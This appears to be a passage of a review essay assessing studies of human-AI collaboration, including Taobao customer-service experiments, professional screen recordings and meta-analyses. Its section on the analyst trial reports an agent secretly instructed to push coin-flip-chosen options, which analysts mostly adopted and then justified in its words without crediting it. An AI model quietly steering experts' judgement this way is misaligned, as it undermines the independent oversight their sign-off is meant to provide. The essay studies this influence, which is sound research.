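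The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that those who handed it the whole task tended to be less skilled at that task. These people might have been slow without AI too, and they would need longer to find the mistakes in a draft. Those who used AI for a single step may already have been quick workers. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the person would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to a way of working.

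The recordings do support the explanation that people slowed down because they had to read and repair the AI's drafts. This extra work is visible on screen, and it would take anybody time. How much time depends on the quality of the drafts, which here came from 2025 AI tools. A better agent leaves less to repair, but the person still has to read the whole draft.

### What the 68.7% measures

Wang and colleagues also tried sharing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it never found the right files. In a second run, a person collected the files from the folders and Manus did the rest. It produced a correct Excel file 68.7% faster than a person who worked alone.

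The team's time can be compared only with that of a person working alone, because the lone agent didn't finish the task. If the person needs 60 minutes for the whole task, the team needs about 19. At the agents' usual speed, the lone agent would have needed about 7 minutes had it succeeded, so the team would have been slower.

Some readers have reversed the comparison. Losey (2025) claims in the headline of *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study*, an article for lawyers, that hybrid teams "Beat Fully Autonomous Agents by 68.7%", and uses the figure to argue that hybrid work should be the standard of care in law and medicine. The marketing news site PPC Land describes the comparison correctly. The original paper makes this mistake somewhat easier, because the caption under the relevant figure says that teaming improves efficiency by 68.7% without giving the baseline.

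Wang and colleagues write about "tasks" that Manus failed, but they seem to give only this one example. There can't have been many others like it, because agents got stuck on finding files in only 2 of the 16 data-analysis runs (12.5%). It isn't clear whether the 68.7% includes the time the person spent collecting the files.

The person didn't need any expertise to help. Opening folders and gathering files is clerical work, and a harness with better file access could have done it. The agent also didn't get a second run without help, which might have succeeded by luck. The example shows that a few minutes of simple help can be enough to save a job when an agent is stuck at the start but can do the rest, though it doesn't show how often agents fail in this way.

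Wang and colleagues conclude more generally from it that agents should do the steps a program can do reliably, like cleaning a spreadsheet, and people should do those that depend on looking at things, like reading scanned bills. This fits their results, in which one freelancer tried to write a program to read the bills and gave up. But this division changes as models get better at reading images, and the newest model known to be in the study is Claude Sonnet 4. Manus, the study's best agent, also led the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, but newer agents have since scored far higher on it.

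### Professionals and newer agents on their own problems

More recent recordings show people and agents working together throughout. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, October 2026) contains 115 hours of video from 50 professionals in 40 occupations. Each participant recorded two sessions of about an hour, working on problems from their own jobs, mostly with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though they could use other AI tools. A related study, *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave professionals problems from existing datasets instead. Using people's own problems makes the work more realistic, but no two participants in *KOLAB* did the same task and nobody did theirs without an agent, so the recordings can't show whether the agent improved the work.

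Annotators found 692 points at which a professional acted on something an AI tool had produced, and sorted them into three groups.

| Response | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as it was | 65.9% | A music producer imports an AI-generated track into a video project |
| Modified | 19.1% | An architect keeps the zoning of Claude's floor plan but redraws walls to fix the route through the lobby and storage |
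| Rejected | 15.0% | A video producer abandons an AI-generated clip because the sound is unusable |

The architect's case shows how much effort a modification can take. Claude delivered the floor plan in about half an hour, and the architect then spent 14 minutes rebuilding it in Revit, a program for designing buildings. The agent could not see this work because it happened outside the chat.

The 65.9% is the share of the agent's output that participants adopted. No outside expert graded that output, so accepting a correct answer and deferring to a wrong one both count as adoption. The share is probably also too high, because under the annotation guidelines a rejection counts only if the person states it explicitly, and output that people silently ignored may not appear at all. Participants also didn't freely choose how much to use the agent, because Hayati and colleagues encouraged them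 to use it at least five times in the first session and at every step in the second.

The lawyers modified 41% of the output, while people in every other field modified at most 22%. The lawyers may have been more cautious, or contracts and filings may need more changes. With 50 people spread over 40 occupations, the difference may also reflect the habits of a few individuals.

Participants rated about 85% of the steps 4 or 5 out of 5, both for the collaboration and for the quality of the output. One dissatisfied participant was a sound designer working on a promotional video for apartments. The designer waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse the whole video, then another 10 for it to analyse a part, and by then had finished most of the remaining work by hand. The collaboration went better once the designer made smaller requests, such as for a particular sound effect. The earlier study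 showed the same pattern with an older model, but this is again only one person's experience.

People rated the collaboration somewhat lower in sessions where they and the agent more often worked at the same time (a correlation of −0.24, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Hayati and colleagues suggest that this is because working in parallel takes extra coordination. People may also start doing something else because the agent is slow or unhelpful, and rate the collaboration lower for the same reason.

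### Can a model tell when the work is going badly?

If software could predict which outputs an expert would reject, the expert could check those first. Hayati and colleagues showed models a video of the work up to the moment the AI delivered its output, then had them predict whether the professional would adopt, modify or reject it.

A model could be right 65.9% of the time by always answering "adopt", so plain accuracy would be misleading. The test instead calculates an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each of the three answers and takes the average. Always answering "adopt" gets 0.79 for that answer and zero for the other two:

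(0.79 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

On the 349 cases that all the models attempted, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.53 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51. Both scores are about twice what a model would get by always giving the same answer, but they come mostly from recognising what people will adopt. For rejections, which matter most to someone deciding what to check, both models had F1 scores of only about 0.25. Showing them more of the earlier work didn't reliably help.

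The models also had to predict how satisfied the professional was with each step, from 1 to 5. Most of the ratings are high, so always predicting 5 gives an average error of 0.68 points. No model did better from video alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with an error of 0.69, but only because it also predicted close to 5 nearly every time. Its average prediction was 4.83 for steps rated 1 and 4.95 for steps rated 5, so a manager who relied on it would learn almost nothing about which steps had gone wrong.

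GPT-6 Astra's guesses were further off on average, at 0.95 points, but their ranking of the steps was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.38 with people's own ratings. The order matters more than the exact number when deciding what to check first, so GPT-6 Astra would be the more useful of the two, though still not reliable.

Models did better when they had more than the video. Gemini 3.8 Flash was off by 0.59 points when it also had the chat log and a graph of the workflow, which beats the constant guess. But four researchers built those graphs largely by hand, using recordings in which the professionals explained what they were doing, and an office with enough people to do this for every job could have them check the work instead.

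## Randomised field experiments in customer service

Randomised experiments assign agents to workers by chance, so they can separate the effect of a way of working from differences between the workers. The screen recordings couldn't do this because the workers had chosen how to work. Several large randomised experiments have taken place in online customer service. At Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, an agent working under human supervision made chats shorter, but customers rated them lower. In an earlier experiment there, the AI only drafted messages for workers to send, and ratings rose slightly.

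### What a working firm adds to a benchmark

When a firm assigns hundreds of workers by chance, the group with the agent and the control group should be about equally skilled and get a similar mix of work. If their results then differ by more than ordinary noise, the agent is the likely cause. The Alibaba studies also compare each group with its own past:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

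If the average rating of workers with the agent falls from 3.5 to 3.4 while the control group's rises from 3.5 to 3.6, the effect is −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. This is twice the drop that a before-and-after comparison would show.

Unlike a benchmark that tests one task at a time, a field experiment can also measure effects on work that the agent doesn't handle. A worker who has an agent may have more time for other customers, or may neglect them to watch the agent.

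Customer service differs from document work in ways that limit what an office manager can learn from these experiments. The average Taobao chat lasts under eight minutes, and company rules set most of the possible answers. The workers aren't experts in the sense used in the earlier studies, and those in the supervision experiment had been in the job for about a year on average. The customer also sees every message as soon as the agent sends it, so a worker who takes over a chat can't take back replies that annoyed the customer, whereas a manager can correct a wrong total before the client opens the file.

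Alibaba counts how often customers come back with the same problem and asks them to rate the chat from 1 to 5, but nobody grades the chats against a rubric. About one in six customers gives a rating.

### Supervising an agent at Taobao

Taobao introduced an AI agent that talks to customers directly in May 2024. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 17-day experiment that August with 647 randomly selected workers. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on suitable chats and handled all other chats themselves. The 345 in the control group handled every chat themselves. The results came out in 2026.

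The agent works out the customer's problem from the order and earlier chats, asks follow-up questions, and applies one of Alibaba's standard procedures. Meanwhile, one monitoring program checks the customer's messages for frustration, and another checks for requests that the agent can't handle. If either program detects what it checks for, it passes the chat to the worker, who has to finish it. This is a supervised takeover because the worker can also step in without an alert.

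In one chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. A worker then took over, and the customer asked where the money was. The worker checked the order, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

The data cover 680,676 chats, but the test of the agent was smaller. Only 39,432 of the chats (5.8%) were of a kind the agent could take, and it handled about 11,500. The total also seems to include the two weeks before the experiment, which served as the baseline.

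### Shorter chats and lower ratings

The table shows how the treated workers' results changed compared with the control group's. Repeat contacts are the share of chats after which the customer returned with the same issue within seven days. An asterisk marks effects that aren't statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Type of chat | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
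| Suitable for the agent | −15.5% | +2.3 points* | −0.41 |
| Not suitable | −1.8% | +0.2 points* | +0.09 |
| All | −3.1% | +0.3 points* | +0.06* |

All of these comparisons are randomised, because Taobao labelled chats as suitable or unsuitable in both groups.

In the suitable chats, the agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved. Repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a small improvement to about 5 more repeat contacts per 100 chats. When the researchers analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Their conclusion that the agent doesn't materially affect whether customers get their problems solved is therefore too strong for these chats.

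Customers rated the other chats 0.09 points higher, even though workers handled these without the agent. There were 16 times as many of these chats as suitable ones, so across all chats this small gain more than offset the drop in the agent's ratings, though the overall rise isn't statistically significant. Treated workers switched away from these customers less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other conversations. They weren't serving fewer customers at once, so the agent seems to have freed some of their attention.

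The experiment has no group in which the agent worked unsupervised, so it can't show how much worse the chats would have gone without the supervisor. It can show only what happened when Taobao replaced a worker with a supervised agent.

### Which failures the workers could fix

To find out when human help worked, the researchers sorted the agent's chats by how they ended. They matched each one to a chat that a worker in the control group had handled from the start, based on factors including the type of issue, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's record. After matching, 11,069 of the agent's chats remained.

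| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program reported a technical problem | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Program reported an upset customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before any alert | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

The published changes in length are different because the researchers read changes in the logarithm of chat length as if they were percentages. For chats in which nobody stepped in, they report a 64.6% reduction, but a change of −0.646 in the logarithm means

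1 − e^(−0.646) ≈ 48%.

When the agent ran into a technical problem, the worker could rescue the chat, though this took some extra time. Customers rated these chats about the same as chats a person handled from start to finish, and came back about as often. When the agent passed on an upset customer, the chat took 50% longer than normal and still did worse on both measures.

These comparisons are observational because the experiment randomised which workers had the agent, not which customers became upset. Some customers would have become angry with a human worker too, and the matching can't identify them from a polite first message. The upset group therefore contains only customers who became upset, while its comparison group also includes customers who didn't. This exaggerates the damage the agent did and makes the workers look worse at repairing it.

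The chats that nobody interrupted should have the opposite bias, since neither the programs nor the workers had detected a problem with them. But their ratings still fell by 0.86 points. Multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats gives a total loss of about 0.45, close to the randomised estimate of 0.41. About two thirds of that loss comes from the uninterrupted chats and less than a fifth from the upset customers. Even perfect rescues would therefore have left most of the loss, although Tuck School of Business's account of the study concentrates on the failed ones.

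These customers didn't come back more often, so the agent probably solved their problems about as well as a worker would have. The researchers suggest that customers disliked the agent's style of communication. Some may also have been annoyed without writing anything that a monitoring program would recognise. Only about one chat in six in this group has a rating, so the result depends on the ratings of a few hundred customers on each side.

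### Stepping in early or late

Programs usually detected upset customers late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Technical alerts and the workers' own interventions came much earlier. The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential, partly because workers make less effort when a chat already looks lost. They link this to learned helplessness, in which people give up because their actions seem to make no difference.

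The difference in effort is modest. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over an upset customer's chat from the agent, compared with about 10 in the other two groups. A language model rated their messages as less proactive but about equally empathetic, and their solutions as less specific. They wrote a smaller share of the conversation, 43% compared with 60% or more, but that would happen with any late takeover because less of the chat remains. They may also have written less because the customer had stopped answering.

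Chats in which workers stepped in on their own initiative went better than those with upset customers, but the workers chose which chats to take and may have picked the ones they thought they could save. The drop in repeat contacts in this group is uncertain, and ratings still fell by half a point. To measure the effect of timing, Taobao would have to randomise it, for example by sending half the alerts at the first sign of irritation and the other half two messages later.

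There is some stronger evidence from debt collection that a person can't fully make up for a bad start by AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls about late payments, using a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers on either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially less effective than people. Having people take over six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original amount than those who had dealt with people throughout. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The result doesn't show whether a takeover on day three would have avoided this lasting effect.

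The findings on technical problems are probably the better guide to document work, because no client sees the agent's mistakes as they happen. Intervening late still has a drawback, since later steps may already depend on the error.

### When the AI drafts and the worker decides

Alibaba had tested an AI assistant for customer service workers a few months earlier, from January 23 to February 19, 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 2,895 of 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job got the assistant. It drafted one message naming the customer's problem and another proposing a solution. The drafts were visible only to the worker, who could send them with one click, edit them first or ignore them.

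Workers used a draft in only 21.5% of their chats, and about 18% of workers never used one. Ni and colleagues therefore report two effects. The first is the average effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not the worker used it. The second is the estimated effect of going from using it in no chats to using it in all of them, for workers who respond to getting access by using it.

| | Effect of access | Effect of use |
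|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 0.0 points* | 0.0 points* |

The second column comes from dividing the effect of access by how much access increased use. For ratings, that is

0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.18.

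This works only if the assistant had no effect on workers who ignored it. Ni and colleagues found no significant change among workers who never used it.

The estimate for repeat contacts is far more precise than in the August experiment, with a standard error of 0.2 points for access. The assistant made almost no difference to whether customers contacted customer service again, probably because it gave workers no new powers. It helped them explain decisions faster and more politely, but a worker who wasn't allowed to refund a late parcel in December still couldn't in February.

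The effect also varied widely between workers. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest ratings before the experiment. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the best workers used the time they saved at the start of a chat to switch to other customers, then answered the first customer more slowly. Their data fit this explanation, although the increase in time spent away is only weakly significant.

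Part of the difference may be regression to the mean. With or without AI, workers who had an unusually bad month tend to get better ratings the next month, and those who had an unusually good month tend to get worse ones. Comparing treated and control workers within each group should cancel this out, but the published averages suggest that it may not have. In the bottom group, ratings rose by 0.80 among workers with the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98, so an estimated effect of 0.81 would mean that the control workers didn't recover at all. In the top group, ratings fell by 0.16 among workers with the assistant, so an estimated effect of −0.28 would mean that the control workers improved even further. Both are the opposite of what usually happens, so unless the averages and the estimates are weighted differently, the real difference in the assistant's effect on strong and weak workers is probably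 smaller.

### Why the two results can't be subtracted

The gain of 0.04 points is an average over all the chats of workers who mostly ignored the assistant, while the loss of 0.41 covers only the chats that suited the agent. The 0.45-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure the effect of letting the worker decide.

The chats also differed. The earlier experiment covered returns, refunds, exchanges and other order problems, while most of the agent's chats in August were about payments and promotions. Workers had been in the job for an average of four months in the first experiment and about a year in the second. One experiment counted repeat contacts within three days and the other within seven, and the AI system had also changed.

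The control groups probably differed too. Alibaba gave the drafting assistant to all workers on February 20, 2024. If they still had it in August, the control workers were already using AI, and the 0.41-point loss is the difference between a supervised agent and a worker with an assistant. Subtracting the results would then count the assistant twice. A direct answer requires one experiment that randomly assigns the same kind of chat to a worker alone, a worker with AI drafts, a supervised agent and an unsupervised agent.

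### Agents that decide on their own

A narrower task may suit an agent without supervision. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang tested an agent that reviews the evidence for a customer's complaint and offers a partial refund without requiring a return. Nearly one million customers took part, and those in the control group had to return the product for a full refund. With the agent, the platform paid more in refunds but spent less on processing, customers bought more afterwards, and profit rose overall. The published summary doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

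The experiment changed both the refund policy and the decision-maker. Customers who could keep the product and get some money back might have been just as pleased if a person had made the offer. The result shows that the two changes together can be beneficial, but crediting the agent's judgement would require a comparison with human workers making the same offers.

Customers also showed signs of strategic behaviour, which could become more costly as they learn what the agent accepts. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use AI to fake evidence for refunds. An agent that judges claims by their pictures is an obvious target for this fraud, though a worker who sees only the same pictures could also be fooled.

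The closest case to document work is an agent that contests chargebacks, which are customers' requests to reverse a card payment. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by three of the same researchers and others, describes it as part of a set of experiments at an online retailer. Contesting a chargeback involves analysing the claim, collecting evidence and writing a persuasive defence. In late 2023, the retailer randomly assigned about 30,000 customers' claims to the agent or to its usual process. The agent's success rate was 15% higher.

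However, the human side was badly understaffed. Sellers ignored more than half of such disputes, leaving three to five outsourced workers to handle them. If half of the control group's roughly 15,000 claims reached four workers over two months, each worker had more than 40 a day. The workers answered most of their claims with templates. The agent beat people who had a few minutes per case, which is little evidence of how it would compare with a specialist who had an hour. The figure also comes from the retailer's own data team, and the researchers had no access to the underlying data.

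In another of these experiments, an unsupervised chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. In these studies, autonomous agents look best when the alternative is little or no human attention.

### Using results from a 2024 agent

In August 2024, Taobao's agent could take fewer than 6% of chats and finished about a third of those, or 2% of all chats, without help. Caixin Global (2025) reported in December 2025 that Alibaba's AI customer service had answered 300 million queries and resolved about 100 million cases without staff. These are the company's totals and don't measure customer satisfaction, but an agent that handles this much work is clearly no longer limited to a few routine payment questions.

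The 2024 figures for speed and ratings are therefore poor forecasts for a current agent. Better models should run into fewer technical problems, which caused 44% of the old agent's chats to go to a worker and were the failures that workers repaired best. If these problems become rare, a larger share of the remaining takeovers will involve upset customers, so workers could look less effective even though the service as a whole has improved.

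Customers' attitudes may change more slowly. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner, half said that generative AI makes dealing with companies easier, but 87% said that the option of reaching a person is essential (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*). Some of the loss in ratings could therefore persist even if an agent solved every problem. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on both Alibaba experiments, told Tuck School of Business that the systems are improving but that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely".

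Wu (2026), in *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, registered three experiments that were due to end in October 2026, with no results posted yet. Students play customers in 1,228 planned conversations and don't know whether a person or an AI agent is answering, which should separate the effect of service quality from that of any dislike of AI. But the experiments compare AI agents with people who work separately from them, so they won't show when a supervisor should step in.

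## Experiments on what experts add when they work with AI

Company rules determined most of what Taobao's workers could tell a customer, but firms hire experts for questions that no rule settles, such as which measure of success to use. An expert's signature on a report is supposed to mean that a qualified person answered those questions. In a randomised trial from October 2026, a coin flip determined which answer an agent favoured, and analysts working with the agent mostly chose that answer.

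In other experiments, adding a person to an AI system improved the result in some tasks and made it worse in others. The effect depends largely on whether the person or the AI would do better alone, and on whether the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 professional analysts work for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The analysts had to estimate the effect of an advisory programme that a fictional farming cooperative had offered to its farms, and recommend whether to expand or end it.

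Along the way, they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
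| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

The right choice depends on what the cooperative wants. If land is scarce, yield per hectare is the natural measure, but if money is tight, yield relative to cost may be better. Weighting by production shows how much total output would change, while equal weights show what a typical farm would gain.

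For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the instructions, and none guessed.

Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched the coin on about 50% of the four analytical decisions. They matched it on 86%. The main measure in the trial is the gap between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative:

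86% − 14% = 72 percentage points.

If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, the analyst would have followed the agent whichever way it leaned on 72% of decisions. On the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless, and half of those choices happened to match the coin.

| What the agent's lean affected | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
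| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The effect on the final recommendation is much smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 35 points. But the agent didn't need to argue for a recommendation to influence it. The way it leaned on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is a rough figure because the analysis was exploratory and the four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each. The mechanism is plausible, though, because an analyst who has chosen a measure, a method, a set of farms and a weighting has largely determined the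 estimate.

### Deference without a wrong answer

Most research on overreliance uses questions with a correct answer and counts how often people accept a wrong suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose questions with no correct answer, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake, and the trial provides no evidence that the analyses got worse. Some may have got better, for instance if the analyst would not have thought about weighting without the agent. All the analysts had an agent, so the trial can't show whether this happened.

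This experiment does separate the agent's influence from the analysts' own judgment. A coin flip has no connection with an analyst's experience or values, so agreement above 50% must come from the agent's influence. In the KOLAB recordings, by contrast, professionals who adopted the AI's output may simply have agreed with it.

Analysts can be influenced without a failure of judgement. Some may have weighed the argument and found it convincing, and the trial can't separate them from those who simply went along. Others may have had no preference, in which case they lost nothing and saved time by taking the suggestion. The analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives on 39% of decisions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article about the trial.

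Indifference can't explain everything, however. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The effect was 53 points, so only about 7% seem to have switched when the agent agreed with them. The 60% may rest on few cases, because the agent stated its position first on 77% of decisions. If the figure includes only opinions that analysts expressed before the agent stated its position, the agent would have opposed about two dozen of them.

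A firm might reasonably ask why any of this matters if both options are sound. One reason is that firms rely on second opinions. Suppose two analysts work separately on a question that experts would normally split evenly on, and both have an agent that favours the same option. If each follows it 86% of the time, they agree on

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of such decisions, compared with 50% without the agent. A manager would probably take their agreement as a sign that the evidence is strong. Different analysts' agents would often share a preference, too. When the agent in the trial had no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

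Asking the experts to explain their decisions wouldn't reveal much of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. The experts may not have been hiding the agent's role, because a person who is asked why yield per hectare is a good measure will normally give a reason without saying who suggested it. But a manager who reads a good justification can't tell whether the expert came up with it.

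### How far the result extends

The biggest limitation is the agent's instructions, which led it to argue for one option and seldom explain why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An ordinary agent may present both. The 86% therefore measures what happens when an agent has a definite view and promotes it. It doesn't measure how often agents do that in normal use, although the 91% suggests that they at least have stable preferences.

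The analysts also knew the statistical methods but not the subject. Someone who had worked for a real cooperative for ten years would know whether it was short of land or money, and would presumably be harder to sway on what to measure. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience as analysts. They did one task with synthetic data, and their answers didn't affect any real farms.

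The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That would be a serious problem for a borderline result, but it's unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

As a remedy, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. Turner recommends a file of standing instructions that tells the agent to point out such choices and explain why the analyst might decide differently. KIberblick advises writing down one's preference before prompting. The trial tested none of these, but it gives some reason to doubt the last one, because analysts who had taken a side still switched to the agent's 60% of the time. They held out the other 40% of the time, though, compared with 14% across all decisions. People who state an opinion may simply be more confident, so finding out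 whether stating one helps would take an experiment that randomly assigned some analysts to do it.

### A hiring test with a trap in it

Deference is easier to judge when the agent's usual approach is wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a data-science task that the company had used in hiring. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. All had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

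The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions said that the data contained no record of who left, so participants had to construct a substitute. When asked to do the whole task at once, the agent made an error called label leakage. For example, it might label everyone with long hours and few meetings a "leaver", then train a model to predict leavers from hours and meetings. The model would be right more than 90% of the time because it had learned the agent's own rule, but nobody would have learned anything about who will resign.

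Two graders scored each notebook (a file that combines code, results and text) for completeness and validity. For completeness, they checked for the required parts: a recommended method, working code, example outputs and a discussion of practical use. For validity, they checked whether the participant dealt sensibly with the missing record and avoided leakage. The researchers also asked participants what they had built, to measure how well they understood it.

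| How they planned the work | People | Share who were experts | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 33% | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 80% | 18% | 65% |

People who left more to the agent tended to produce more complete notebooks but understand them less. Human involvement had a correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding. Two designers delivered everything the task required but scored zero on understanding, while one data scientist scored 100% on understanding and 12.5% on completeness.

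Experts more often left the work incomplete so they could check it. Only 2 of the 8 produced fully working code with example outputs, compared with 6 of the 12 novices. The time limit partly explains this, since real applicants had several days. With an afternoon, the careful experts might have finished too. But not every expert was careful. One passed the whole job to three sub-agents, who took longer than expected, and the expert ran out of time before reading the result.

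### Did the experts produce more valid work?

Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Their data suggest this but don't establish it. Participants with a good understanding of their work averaged 62% for validity and the others averaged 51%, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

The scoring may also favour participants who built little. A notebook loses no validity points for steps the participant never reached, so someone who spent the half hour exploring the data without training a model couldn't lose points for leakage. Comparing only participants who trained a model is fairer.

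| | Trained a model | Had label leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Novices | 9 | 7 | 78% |

One more expert with leakage would have reversed the order. None of the 11 people affected noticed the problem. Only two participants did, both data scientists, so the two novices without leakage seem to have avoided it by luck.

The study has no group of agents working alone, but the researchers' trial runs, in which the agent fell into the trap by default, provide a rough baseline. Only 4 of the 15 cases with human involvement ended in a sound model, and the person knew why it mattered in only two of those. That is a poor result, given that the fault was almost explicit in the instructions.

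Some of the difficulty arises even without agents. In a second part of the study, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out a group of employees, an error that was visible in the text. Nobody noticed that it discussed the meaning of a negative correlation that was practically zero (−0.005), an error they had to check the numbers to find. An expert who reviews an agent's finished report needs the ability to check it against the numbers more than the ability to spot errors visible in the text.

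Two participants had agents check their own work, but neither learned about the leakage. One had the agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks.

Participants were not good judges of their own work. Those who trusted AI more beforehand tended to be more confident in their results (a correlation of +0.68), but their notebooks were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved when working with agents than they had said they were, and none were more involved. One designer claimed to lead the work but then sent only two prompts in the session.

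The study tested 20 people from one company on one task and measured expertise by self-rating, so its results are mostly useful for suggesting what a larger experiment should test. A newer agent might also avoid the leakage without help, which would remove this reason for needing an expert.

### Hundreds of experiments, and a better baseline

Individual studies can depend heavily on the task, so it helps to look at averages. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, all of which had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is essentially

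g = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation.

If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the first group scored 2.3 points lower.

*AutoAnalysis*, an update the same researchers published in October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
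| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People do better with AI than without it, but on average a human-AI team does worse than its stronger member would alone. Most studies can show only the gain over people working alone, because just 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update include a score for AI alone.

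The "better of the two" is a slightly unfair baseline because researchers pick it after seeing the scores. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good and a study measures each on 50 independent samples. By chance, the one with the higher score will be about 0.08 standard deviations above its true level on average, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.23 or 0.35.

Results also varied a lot around the average. In the 2024 analysis, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the stronger of the two (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Their example is an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

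| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |

A calculation supports their explanation. It assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, and that the team is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. The person's judgement then matters only when exactly one of them is right. For hotel reviews, that is 48% of cases, and the team's 69% accuracy implies that people chose the right answer in about 60% of them. Always trusting the AI would have given them the right answer in 69% of these cases. For birds, people chose the right answer in about 86% of the cases where exactly one was right, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

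More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*, and the AI is the stronger of the two, a person adds something only by resolving more than

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

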